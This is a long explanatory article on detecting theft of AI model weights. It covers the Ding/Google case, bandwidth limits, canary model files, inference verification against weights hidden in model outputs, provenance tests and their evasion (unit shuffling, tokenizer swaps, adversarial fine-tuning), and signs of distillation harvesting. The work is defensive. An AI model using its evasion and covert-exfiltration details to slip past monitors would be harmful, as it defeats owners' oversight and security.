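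The espionage counts failed because of the same dates. Ding's contacts with Chinese state bodies came in the autumn of 2023, months after the main uploads had ended. The judge found it very hard to infer Ding's intent in April from what he did that autumn, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors pointed out that Ding downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, after those contacts, but the judge doubted that this was a second theft because Ding already had the documents. On 20 August he threw out all seven espionage counts and let the seven theft counts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

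The maximum sentence was ten years for each theft count. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. His fine was $2,500 according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026), but $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

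### Chats and conversations

The espionage counts failed for lack of evidence about what Ding intended when he uploaded the files. File logs rarely contain such evidence, but employees' conversations with AI systems that their employers pay for might, because employees now use them to plan their work and sometimes their departures.

Law360's *App Says Ex-Engineer Stole Secrets, Used AI To Plan Move* covers a suit that Dorsia, a members-only hospitality platform, filed in a New York state court in November 2026. Dorsia alleges that a former senior engineer used a company-paid account with Anthropic's Claude to plan his move to a rival start-up, Rumor, and ignored Claude's warnings that he would be "toast" if he took confidential information.

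If the allegations are true, the chats are dated evidence that he knew he shouldn't take the material. Asking what one may keep is weak evidence by itself, because an employee trying to follow the rules would ask too. It becomes strong evidence when the logs show the same person copying the files after reading the answer. The employer can read such chats only if it has access to the account, so it won't see those of an employee who plans a theft in a personal account.

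Confidential information can be stolen without anyone opening a file. In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room to capture confidential conversations about the company's technology. The device was inside toilet paper behind a television, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case* reports that a court kept him in custody after prosecutors argued that he had "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia". He has pleaded not guilty.

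Document access logs would not show a recorder in a meeting room. An owner that suspects one has to search the room, then use badge entries and camera footage to work out who could have placed it. Even after finding the device, the owner may not know which conversations it captured or who has heard them.

### Moving a terabyte

Weights are easier to monitor because of their size. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Sending it over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 2.2 hours. Ding's 14,000 pages, at a generous megabyte each, would fill about 14 gigabytes, roughly a seventieth as much.

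An owner can use this by limiting how much data may leave the servers that hold the weights. The minimum time for a theft over the network is the size of the model divided by the permitted rate:

| Permitted outgoing rate | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days |

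Thirteen minutes is too short for a security team to react, but nine days may be enough. A sensible owner would leave a margin, since a thief might settle for a smaller, less precise copy.

Large transfers of weights also have fewer innocent explanations than document downloads. A company copies weights to new data centres, backups and the servers that answer customers, but it plans those transfers in advance. Software can compare each transfer with a list of approved jobs and destinations, and a terabyte being sent to an unlisted address warrants immediate investigation.

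Someone can get around a limit on network traffic by carrying data out on a portable drive, which can easily hold a terabyte. To guard against this, the owner depends on its records of device connections and on physical security. The limit also has to be high enough to serve customers. A service that produces a million tokens a second, at about four bytes of text each, sends out about 350 gigabytes a day, enough to carry a terabyte in three days.

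### Canaries for model files

A canary is a decoy that no honest user has a reason to touch. NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* gives the example of a fake password left where an intruder would find it. If anyone tries to log in with it, the company that planted it gets an alert. NVIDIA adapted the idea to model files.

NVIDIA's researchers made decoy model files that alert the owner when someone loads them. The decoys use Pickle, a common format for saving models. A Pickle file can contain instructions that the computer carries out when it loads the file, a weakness that attackers use to spread malicious software. The researchers added an instruction to look up an internet address unique to each decoy. A monitoring service watches for the lookup and tells the owner which decoy someone has loaded. The security team puts the file in a private store under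 a tempting name and waits, possibly for months.

Canaries catch fewer thieves than general monitoring but produce far fewer false alarms. Suppose each of the two thieves at the 5,000-person company has a 30% chance of loading the decoy in a given year, and one innocent employee loads it out of curiosity. Thieves would then cause an expected 0.6 alarms and innocent staff 1, so the chance that a thief caused any given alarm is about 38%, compared with 4% for general monitoring. These numbers are invented, and automatic scanners that open every file could add false alarms. NVIDIA claims few false positives only for canaries "placed properly".

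NVIDIA itself recommends safer file formats that can't carry instructions, and this kind of canary doesn't work in those. The alert also works only if the thief's computer is connected to the internet. If it is, the lookup may come from outside the owner's network, which would be good evidence that a copy had left the company. The lookup might not identify the thief, because such lookups usually pass through an internet provider's servers.

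### Data hidden in a model's answers

Even with traffic limits and decoy files in place, an attacker who controlled a server that runs the model could steal its weights. The server holds the weights and must send answers to customers, so the attacker could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers and collect them from outside. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes detecting this by checking whether the model produced the answers that the server sent.

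A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one using a pseudorandom number generated from a starting value called the seed. Running the same model again with the same prompt and seed should produce the same answer.

In practice the two answers often differ, though usually at only a few tokens. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the total depends slightly on the order of addition. On an AI chip, that order depends partly on how many other requests the chip is handling. The resulting differences are tiny, but they occasionally change which token is chosen when two are almost tied. A verifier has to allow for differences caused by rounding but still flag any others.

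The proposed system works in four steps:

1. The company records every prompt, answer and seed in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed.
2. A separate, trusted machine takes a random sample of the answers and runs the model on them again.
3. For each token, it estimates how likely an honest server was to choose that token, given the seed and normal rounding differences.
4. If the likelihood falls below a threshold, the system flags the token, and the security team reviews significant discrepancies.

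The company sets the threshold by testing the system on legitimate traffic. Checking an answer takes less computing time than writing it, because the machine already has the full text and can process all of it at once.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open-weight models with between 3 billion and 30 billion weights. For the largest, they calculate that an attacker who wants to avoid detection would be limited to less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity for hidden data. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model through 1,000 gigabytes of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of about one. By then the owner may have found the intruder, or the model may no longer be worth stealing.

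The paper's abstract puts the false-positive rate for this result below 1%, but its list of contributions puts it at 0.01%. A million checks of honest output would produce up to 10,000 false flags at the first rate and 100 at the second. A company would want to measure the rate on its own servers anyway, since leading models are much larger than the ones in the experiments.

A flag means the server did not run the model correctly, and the usual cause may well be a bug or a wrong setting. The researchers count this as a benefit because the system also helps engineers find faults. An investigator could tell a bug from data hidden in the answers by checking who received the odd ones. A bug should affect customers more or less at random, whereas hidden data has to reach whoever is collecting it.

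The guarantee also holds only if the attacker does not control the verifier or the log, cannot predict which answers the verifier will check, and has no other way to get the data out, such as stealing a disk. The system would not flag a rival that collects answers through ordinary accounts, because the model did generate those answers.

### Whether a rival received or used anything

Google's logs proved that Ding copied the documents, but prosecutors offered no evidence that he forwarded them to anyone or opened them after the upload. His lawyer told the jury, "He never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them." Expert witnesses disagreed about how useful the documents would be to a competitor, which is a separate question from whether anyone tried to use them. According to prosecutors, their experts testified that the documents would let Ding skip much of the work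 of designing an AI supercomputer. A defence expert found it very implausible that anyone could rebuild even part of the system from them.

In August 2023 Ding uploaded a video of a product demonstration from his work laptop and made it available to anyone with the link. Three days later an executive at MiraclePlus watched it. Prosecutors alleged that the video showed Ding explaining technology that Google had built. This was the closest the logs came to showing that someone outside Google received its secrets, but it is weak evidence that MiraclePlus learned one, because a demonstration can impress an investor without revealing how the product works.

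More telling evidence came from private messages on WeChat, a Chinese messaging service. Google's logs could not have contained them. In August 2022 Rongshu's chairman asked Ding whether he knew an internal Google library and suggested that he tell Rongshu's engineers about it. Ding replied that it would be better to discuss it when he was back, and added that the documents were confidential but that a person's knowledge is not once they leave a job. The exchange shows that Rongshu was interested in what Ding knew, but not that he told the company anything secret.

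The US government nevertheless sanctioned companies linked to Ding on 19 October 2026, naming Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three related investment partnerships, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The law it used covers foreign persons who take part in or benefit from significant theft of US trade secrets, and it doesn't require a jury to find that any of them received a document. Google would have to prove more to win a trade secret claim against MiraclePlus.

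An owner's logs cover only its own systems. Even though Ding's personal account was with Google's own cloud service, the FBI obtained a search warrant to examine its contents, and found more than 1,000 confidential files. If he had passed them to a rival, the records of who opened them and what those people built would have been on the rival's computers.

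## Tests for copied weights in a rival's model

A developer who copies a model starts with someone else's trained weights instead of the random weights used to train a model from scratch. Further training usually changes the copied weights only slightly, so the model keeps a resemblance to its source that would almost never arise by chance. Provenance tests check for this resemblance. They can expose a copy even if the owner's logs contain no sign of theft, as long as the owner can examine the rival's model or at least query it.

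### What counts as derivation

One model derives from another if its developer started from the other's weights. The developer may have fine-tuned them, continued the pre-training, removed some layers (pruning) or averaged them with the weights of related models (merging). In upcycling, the developer turns an ordinary model into a "mixture of experts", which contains many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token.

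Two models can also be alike because their developers used the same published architecture, because they were trained on the same text and so learned the same facts and phrases, or because one was distilled from the other, meaning it was trained on the other's answers. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, which describes a free tool for comparing open-weight models, warn that no test on weights can detect distillation, because it doesn't copy any weights. So a rival whose model shows no sign of copied weights may still have trained it on answers harvested from the company's model.

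*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests the null hypothesis, or default assumption, that two models' weights are independent. This holds if the models started from separate random weights, even if they were trained on identical data or one was trained to imitate the other.

The test produces a p-value, the probability of seeing a resemblance at least as strong as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. A p-value of 0.01 means that one unrelated pair in a hundred would look at least that similar. Reading it as a 1% chance that the rival is innocent would be the prosecutor's fallacy again. A likelihood ratio also requires knowing how often copied models produce the same result, which the p-value leaves out.

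### Why the order of hidden units gives a copy away

Much of a language model consists of feed-forward layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another by way of thousands of intermediate values called hidden units. In most recent models the calculation is

output = D(σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux)

Here x is the incoming list, and G, U and D are tables of weights. Each hidden unit has one row in G, one row in U and one column in D. The function σ adjusts each number separately, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Multiplying by D then adds up the units' contributions.

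Because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, a developer can swap the rows of units 1 and 2 in both G and U, and their columns in D, without changing the model's answers. A layer with only 10 hidden units has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings, and each layer of Llama 3.1-8B, one of Meta's open-weight models, has 14,336 units.

The order of a model's units is arbitrary and comes from its random starting weights. Ordinary training treats all the units alike, so shuffling them before training gives the same result as shuffling them afterwards. If a rival's model started independently, its unit 7 is no more likely to resemble the owner's unit 7 than the owner's unit 4,012, but if it started from the owner's weights, the two unit 7s probably still resemble each other.

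Zhu and colleagues use this to calculate a p-value without training any more models:

1. Measure the similarity between the owner's weights and the suspect's.
2. Shuffle the owner's hidden units at random and measure the similarity again.
3. Repeat the shuffle T times and count the shuffled copies that are at least as similar to the suspect as the original is.

p = (1 + number of shuffled copies at least as similar) ÷ (T + 1)

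If none of 99 shuffled copies matches the rival's model as well as the original does, p is 1/100. Under the null hypothesis the original is another random ordering, so it comes first out of 100 exactly 1% of the time. This holds however the rival trained its model. The owner only has to know that its own training treated the hidden units alike.

Reaching a p-value of one in a billion this way would take a billion shuffles. A faster version of the test pairs each hidden unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether the pairing follows the original order. It does this for every layer and combines the results.

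Zhu and colleagues tried the tests on 21 open-weight models with the same architecture, which make 210 pairs. The tests identified all 69 related pairs, and the faster versions gave p-values too small for a computer to store as ordinary numbers. The unrelated pairs had unremarkable p-values, such as 0.25 and 0.88. One related model, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as its ancestor Llama 2 was originally trained on.

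The most useful control for a dispute between companies used two models that had the same architecture and training data and differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data. The researchers compared them at four points during training and found no sign of dependence, so the shared data and recipe did not produce a false alarm.

### Miqu and the problem of common ancestors

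In 2024 a model called Miqu-70B leaked from Mistral, a French AI company. Zhu and colleagues compared it with Meta's Llama 2-70B and got a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷. Comparing two other models of the same architecture with Llama 2 gave p-values of 0.571 and 0.539. Miqu therefore shares an origin with Llama 2, and the researchers conclude that Miqu derives from Llama 2.

Meta had published Llama 2's weights, so the result isn't evidence of theft. The test also can't tell whether one model was derived from the other or both were derived from a third. If a company had built its own model on Llama 2, that model would match Miqu and every other model derived from Llama 2, and the company might wrongly conclude that Mistral had copied its work. An owner therefore needs to check both models against public ones before accusing anyone.

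The tiny p-values can also make readers overconfident. A p-value of 10⁻³⁰⁷ rules out coincidence, but the chance that someone mixed up two files is far higher than that. Research models are sometimes mislabelled. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which tests a different method, reports strong evidence that a widely used model was not trained on the dataset named in its documentation. The strength of a match as evidence depends on who obtained the files, how they checked them, and whether both models could have a common ancestor.

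### Copies in disguise

A rival that knows about the test can defeat it by shuffling the hidden units of its copy. The copy works exactly as before, but its unit 7 no longer corresponds to unit 7 in the original model.

Zhu and colleagues' robust version pairs the hidden units of the two models twice, once by the outputs of G and once by the outputs of U, and compares the two pairings instead of relying on the original order. Any shuffle that leaves the answers unchanged must move a unit's rows in G and U together. The two pairings should therefore agree in a disguised copy and be independent of each other in an unrelated model.

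The researchers can't prove that this version yields a true p-value. On the 141 unrelated pairs, its results were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values would be, and for related pairs they were practically zero. To try to defeat the test, the researchers took Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, replaced one feed-forward layer at a time with a new layer twice as wide, and trained the replacement from scratch to do the same job. The test still detected the relationship in all 32 layers. It also works between models of different shapes, and it identified which layers Meta had reused from Llama 3.1-8B in a smaller model.

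A rival could also change the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. It would then have to replace the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, simulated this with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They threw away its embeddings, switched to another tokenizer and retrained the model on 12 billion tokens.

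Their test takes the tokens that both vocabularies contain and finds the rotation that best lines up one model's embeddings with the other's. If the models are related, this rotation is close to a simple reordering of the n numbers in each embedding. A score c measures how close, with a maximum of n, and gives approximately

p ≤ n! × e^(−c²/2)

The factor n! corrects for the test's search through every possible reordering. In the experiment, n was 896. After 1.64 billion tokens the score was 94.5, too low to be statistically significant. By 3.28 billion tokens the score had reached 179.6, giving a p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰, and it continued to rise. The new embeddings had to work with the old layers, which presumably pulled them back towards the original arrangement.

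Adding random noise is a cruder disguise that also damages the model. When Zhang and Goldstein added noise as large as the embeddings to another small Qwen model, its score on a multiple-choice exam fell from 50.4% to 27.1%, barely better than guessing. The score on the test for copied weights stayed at 99.8% of its maximum.

These attacks are fairly blunt. *modelDNA* combines four measures of similarity, often called fingerprints, and a deliberate rotation of the weights defeats three of them. Bin Adil and Aamir, who built it, also cite published attacks that beat fingerprints previously thought robust. In its main benchmark, *modelDNA* found the right parent for all 13 derived models and produced no false matches in 107 comparisons. With so few comparisons, the true rate of false matches could still be almost 3%, and none of the 13 developers was trying to hide anything.

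*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports a harder trial, in which the attacker knows exactly how the fingerprint works. This fingerprint compares how the two models' internal calculations unfold on a set of test texts. The attacker trains the copy to minimise

task loss + λ × similarity to the original

The first term keeps the model useful, the second makes its fingerprint less like the owner's, and λ sets the balance between them. The owner kept 200 test texts private, so the attacker had to use its own texts. For one model with 7 billion weights, raising λ from 5 to 10 hardly reduced the similarity on the private texts any further, but performance dropped substantially.

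That is encouraging for owners, but the attack lasted only 1,000 training steps. A rival that had saved the cost of a whole training run could afford to spend far more on disguising the copied weights.

### Agreement with control models

Many rivals sell access to a model without releasing its weights. A company that suspects copying can still send the rival's model questions, and the simplest test is to count how often its answers match those of the company's own model.

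Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send both models the same T prompts and compare only the first token of each answer:

μ = (number of prompts on which the two models choose the same token) ÷ T

The test compares how the suspect and the owner's model continue random prompts. The prompts have no obvious continuation, since almost any model will complete "To be or not to" in the same way. The test also compares the suspect with control models, which do similar work but certainly aren't its ancestors, to find out how much agreement is normal. It indicates derivation only if the suspect agrees with the owner's model significantly more often than with every control.

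Suppose a suspect model agrees with the owner's model on 40% of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 30%. The gap is about eight times its standard error, so luck in the choice of prompts is not a plausible explanation. But the gap could be just as large without any copying if the suspect and the owner's model had both been trained on the same medical textbooks and the controls had not.

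The researchers evaluated the test on two collections totalling more than 600 models. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90–95% of the derivations it reported were real, and it found 80–90% of all real derivations. Using more prompts revealed more derivations but also produced more false positives, because the test began to pick up weaker similarities that had other causes. When the tester named the suspected parent model in advance, as its owner would, nearly all positive results were correct.

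Poorly chosen controls make the test unreliable. In the more varied collection, which included specialised medical and coding models, fewer than 10% of the reported derivations were real when the test used only four randomly chosen controls. The owner of a coding model needs other coding models as controls. The researchers also assumed that nobody was trying to evade the test.

Kuditipudi and colleagues later found that independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a model and one derived from it. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compared the words that models activate internally in response to 250 factual prompts. Independent models trained on identical data scored 0.48 for similarity, while fine-tuned versions of the same base model scored 0.39. An owner using either kind of comparison could wrongly accuse a company that bought the same dataset and miss one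 that had copied its weights.

An owner can measure how often a model gives each possible one-token answer, rather than collecting one answer to each of many prompts. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses this to check whether two services run the same model. At the threshold where the two error rates are equal, the method wrongly matches 7.3% of different models and misses 7.3% of identical ones. A match is therefore about 13 times as likely when the models are the same as when they differ, which is useful evidence but well short of proof.

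The method measured a distance of 0.141 between the fingerprints of Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, and an open-weight Qwen model. Two samples from a single model are typically 0.140 apart. A poor match doesn't rule out copied weights, however. An NVIDIA model derived from Llama 3.3 looked closer to Qwen than to any Llama model because heavy post-training had overwritten its inherited behavior.

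### The order of the training data

Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid the problem of shared data by looking for something that only the owner's training run could have left. Models remember recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones. Developers usually shuffle their data at random before training, so the finished model contains a faint record of that particular order. The researchers call this memory "palimpsestic", after parchments on which traces of old writing survive beneath the new.

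To run the test, the owner takes a sample of its training examples and notes when each one appeared. It then asks the suspect model how probable it finds each example, and calculates

φ = ρ(log-likelihood of each example, its position in training)

The log-likelihood is the logarithm of that probability. The symbol ρ stands for Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if later examples always have higher likelihoods and about 0 if order makes no difference. Some texts are easier to predict than others regardless of their place in the order, so the test works better if the owner first subtracts the log-likelihoods that an unrelated reference model assigns to the same texts.

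A rival's model trained on exactly the same documents in a different order should show no correlation with the company's training order, which is a big advantage over counting matching answers. The test works even if the order is public, but keeping it secret rules out the possibility that someone else trained on the same data in the same order.

The correlations were typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. With a correlation of 0.01, the p-value is about 0.16 for 10,000 examples, which is too high to count as evidence, but roughly 10⁻²³ for a million.

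The researchers tried the method on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models with public training records. The p-value was 10⁻⁸ or lower for all but six. Among the Pythia models, the three weakest results came from small models that had, in effect, escaped detection because fine-tuning had made them much worse at predicting ordinary text.

The test is easiest if the suspect's API returns probabilities. If it returns only text, the owner can estimate them by sampling answers. The researchers sampled one token for each of three million passages and obtained a p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ for an unmodified OLMo model. In practice, owners might hesitate to send a rival millions of passages from their training data, which is also secret.

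If the owner has only text that the suspect model wrote, such as posts on a social network, the researchers repeat the last part of the original model's training several times with the data reshuffled. They then check whether the text is more probable under the original than under the retrained versions. With 640 tokens of text from a 7-billion-weight OLMo model, the median p-value was about 0.0014. In experiments on much smaller models, the method stopped working once the copy had been fine-tuned on 1% as much text as the original was pre-trained on.

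A positive result from the training-order test shows that the suspect model depends in some way on the owner's training run. This is less specific than what Zhu and colleagues' test shows. In principle, a model trained on answers from the owner's model could also test positive, so the result wouldn't prove that someone had copied the weights.

### Ellipses in the output probabilities

*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes a geometric trace of the final layer that a model's probabilities also contain. Just before choosing a token, the model rescales its internal state, a vector of d numbers, to a fixed length, which places it on the surface of a sphere. The final layer then stretches, rotates and shifts this sphere into an ellipse in many dimensions, so every set of probabilities the model produces corresponds to a point on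 that ellipse.

An owner that knows its own final layer can run the calculation backwards:

x = (W⁺ℓ − β) ÷ γ

Here ℓ is the list of log-probabilities, adjusted to average zero. W⁺ reverses the final table of weights as far as possible, and β and γ are the owner's shift and stretch. The length of x should be 1 if the answer came from the owner's model, and is almost certainly different if it came from any other model.

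In a comparison of four open-weight models, the correct model always fitted best, by several orders of magnitude. The test also separated the final version of one model, Olmo 2, from the version saved just before it. This precision limits the test's use against theft, because a rival that fine-tunes a stolen model will normally change the final layer, or could easily do so, and the probabilities will then move to a different ellipse. The researchers say the signature is less robust than a fingerprint. It would still catch a rival running an unmodified copy.

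The signature is hard to fake, which matters if a rival accuses the owner of inventing evidence. Without the weights, the only known way to produce convincing false probabilities is to work out the ellipse from the model's outputs. The time this takes grows with the sixth power of d, so doubling d makes it take 64 times as long.

A developer can make copying easier to detect by planting a signature in its model. Zhu and colleagues describe an earlier method in which the developer fine-tunes the model on a secret random string, then later gives a suspect model the beginning of the string to see whether it supplies the rest. An unrelated model would almost never guess a long string correctly, and the check needs only the suspect model's text output. But the developer must plant the string before the theft, and a rival may erase it with further training.

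### Llama3-V and MiniCPM

In June 2024 investigators compared Llama3-V, a new model that could interpret images, with MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an earlier Chinese model. Bin Adil and Aamir describe Llama3-V as substantially copied, and say it was one of several cases discovered only because someone with the right skills spent a weekend investigating.

Part of the evidence was the model's unusual ability to read inscriptions from oracle bones, which carry some of the earliest Chinese writing. Zhang and Goldstein report that investigators showed the model these inscriptions and asked for the modern characters. Few developers would train a model to do this, so a model developed independently would be unlikely to give the same answers.

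The strength of this evidence depends on who else had the training data. If the inscriptions and their transcriptions were public, both developers could have used them. If they were private, the shared answers are very strong evidence of some kind of taking. Even then, the answers alone can't show what the rival took, because its model could have learned the readings from the other model's answers rather than from copied weights. Shared mistakes would be stronger evidence than shared correct readings, since two models can arrive at the correct reading independently.

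### Pangu and Qwen

The dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE was much less clear. Huawei released the model's weights on 30 June 2025. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), published on 4 July by a group calling itself HonestAGI, claimed that Huawei had upcycled the model from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B.

The group's method reduces each model to a few curves. An attention layer, which combines information from different tokens, has four main tables of weights, known as Q, K, V and O. For each table, the method calculates how widely the weights vary in every layer:

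σ = standard deviation of all the weights in that layer's table

For each table, the method plots σ as a curve from the first layer to the last. It then calculates the correlation between the two models' curves.

| Table of weights | Correlation between Pangu and Qwen |
|---|---|
| Q | 0.867 |
| K | 0.928 |
| V | 0.939 |
| O | 0.973 |
| Average | 0.927 |

Most other pairs in the paper scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Yoon and colleagues also showed that a Qwen model with a documented history of upcycling kept its parent's pattern, and that Pangu and Qwen had similar curves in their feed-forward layers. Another clue was a notice in Huawei's published code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", according to zhangxinyue (2025) in the news site TMTPost.

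Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied on 5 July that it had produced Pangu by further training another company's model, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The lab said it had trained Pangu on Huawei's own Ascend chips. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that the lab acknowledged drawing on open-source projects for the code of some basic components. That would explain the copyright notice, because a developer can reuse published code and still train the weights from scratch. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub, according to The Decoder.

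A correlation of 0.927 means little until one knows how often unrelated models score as high. The method reduces billions of weights to a few dozen numbers per curve. Those numbers aren't independent observations, because neighbouring layers tend to be alike, and two smooth curves that both rise towards the end will correlate strongly whatever their origin. Yoon and colleagues themselves suggest that the curves reflect architecture as well as training history. Their broadest comparison covered only 12 models, several from the same families.

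Later evaluations of the measure have had conflicting results. On a benchmark that Zhang and Goldstein used, it caught 99.2% of derived models at a threshold that flagged 1% of unrelated ones. But *Who Built This Model?* (2026) found that it gives high scores even to unrelated models, while two other measures scored the same models near zero. Both results can be correct if the unrelated models in the second study had more similar curves than those in the first.

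The disagreement greatly affects the conclusion. If the benchmark is a good guide and Pangu's score clears the threshold, the likelihood ratio is about 99, which would raise a 5% prior probability of copying to 84%. If half of comparable independent models would score as high, the ratio is at most 2, and the same prior would rise to at most about 10%. The feed-forward curves don't resolve the disagreement either, because whatever makes one set of curves alike may affect the others.

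The published correlation therefore justified a closer look but did not prove derivation. Zhang and Goldstein still list Pangu among "models of unclear origin". A better test would compare individual weights or hidden units, as the robust methods do, and show the results next to those for independent models of a similar design.

Alibaba had published Qwen's weights, so proving that Huawei's model was derived from them would not have made this a trade secret case. The questions would have been whether Huawei had followed Qwen's licence and told the truth about its own training.

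### Rivals that keep their models private

Anyone could download Pangu and Qwen and repeat the comparison. But the leading companies mostly keep their weights private, and a rival that had stolen some would have an extra reason to do so. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026), which identifies models from the internal pattern behind their refusals, names the need for direct access to the weights as its main practical limitation.

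| Test | What the owner needs from the rival | What the owner must supply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of hidden units | Weights | Its own weights | Shuffling the units defeats it |
| Robust matching | Weights | Its own weights | No exact p-value |
| Agreement of answers | Answers to about 3,000 prompts | Suitable control models | Shared data can look like copying |
| Order of training data | Probabilities or sampled answers for 100,000 to 5 million passages | Its training data in order | Reveals the data to the rival |
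| Output ellipse | Probabilities for thousands of tokens | Its own final layer | A changed final layer defeats it |
| Planted string | Text answers | A string planted before the theft | Further training may erase it |

A rival that offers an API can withhold probabilities, which makes the ellipse test impossible and the training-order test much more expensive. It can also block accounts that send strange prompts in bulk.

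None of these tests helps if the rival never lets outsiders use the model. The rival could run stolen weights only for its own engineers, or use them to write training data for a new model that starts from random weights. Tests for copied weights would not flag the new model, because it learned from the stolen model's outputs (distillation) and did not inherit its weights. The rival would have to pay for a second training run, but it could then sell the new model without exposing the stolen one.

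A court can get around this secrecy by ordering the rival to give its weights to a neutral expert, who could compare them with the owner's without showing either company the other's. Zhang and Goldstein's method compares one pair of tables at a time, so the rival might not have to hand over the whole model at first. The expert would also need to confirm that the weights belong to the model the rival sells. The expert could do this by running the complete model on a sample of prompts and comparing its answers with those of the public service. If the service reports probabilities, the expert can also check whether they lie on the ellipse defined by the final layer that the rival submitted.

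## Signs that a rival is harvesting a model's answers

A rival that trains on the answers of an owner's model copies no weights, so comparing weights won't expose it. But it usually has to collect the answers through the owner's own interface, where the owner can record every question, the account that asked it and how that account paid. Harvesting is hard to distinguish from ordinary use in these records because the owner's best customers also ask millions of questions.

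### Why a single prompt reveals nothing

Anthropic has published an approximation of a prompt that harvesters repeatedly sent to Claude. They told Claude that it was an expert data analyst and asked for insights "grounded in real data and supported by complete and transparent reasoning". An honest customer, such as a bank, is about as likely to write this prompt as a harvester, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. The harvesters became visible only when variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

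Counting the requests from each account doesn't help much either, because harvesters spread their traffic across many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes more than 400,000 requests over 20 days to Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company that also trains AI models. The requests came through more than 1,500 accounts, or about 13 a day from each. A single programmer could easily send more. At the peak of a campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, some 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day, or about 850 each. A limit on requests per account might have caught Alibaba's accounts but not Xiaomi's. An owner has to work out which accounts belong together before it can measure one customer's total requests.

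### Telling a harvester from a heavy customer

The signs in the table come from Anthropic and from *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, an advisory that the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published on 8 September 2026. Each sign can also have an innocent cause.

| Sign | Innocent cause | What the owner can check |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt template, thousands of times | Software that wraps every user's question in fixed instructions | Whether the questions inside the template look like real users' questions |
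| Narrow focus on a valuable skill | A start-up that sells a coding assistant | Whether the start-up has a product |
| Accounts that start and stop together | Scheduled overnight jobs | Whether the accounts claim to be unrelated |
| One payment method behind many accounts | An employer paying for its staff | Whether the names match the employer |
| A new account at maximum usage at once | A business moving from another provider | Whether the business exists |

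Sudden maximum usage is suspicious because most new customers are still building the application they want the model for, so their usage climbs gradually, while a harvester may already have its list of questions. The agencies also suggest comparing an account's usage with its subscription, because a flat monthly fee makes answers very cheap for someone who uses the account to its limit around the clock. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the advisory describes thousands to millions of queries on a single topic, and accounts that frequently switch between models.

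An owner can't treat these signs as independent. The start-up with the coding assistant will send a fixed template, ask only about code and run jobs on a schedule, all because it sells one product. In an example with invented numbers, 20 of an owner's 10,000 largest customers are harvesting. All three signs appear in 80% of the harvesters and 2% of the other customers. If the owner flags every customer that shows all three, it flags 16 harvesters and about 200 others, so only about 7% of the flagged customers are harvesting.

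Suppose the owner next looks for concealment, such as disposable email addresses or connections routed through private homes, and finds it in 12 of the 16 harvesters and 2 of the 200 others. The proportion of harvesters rises to 86% among these 14, because legitimate businesses rarely need to hide.

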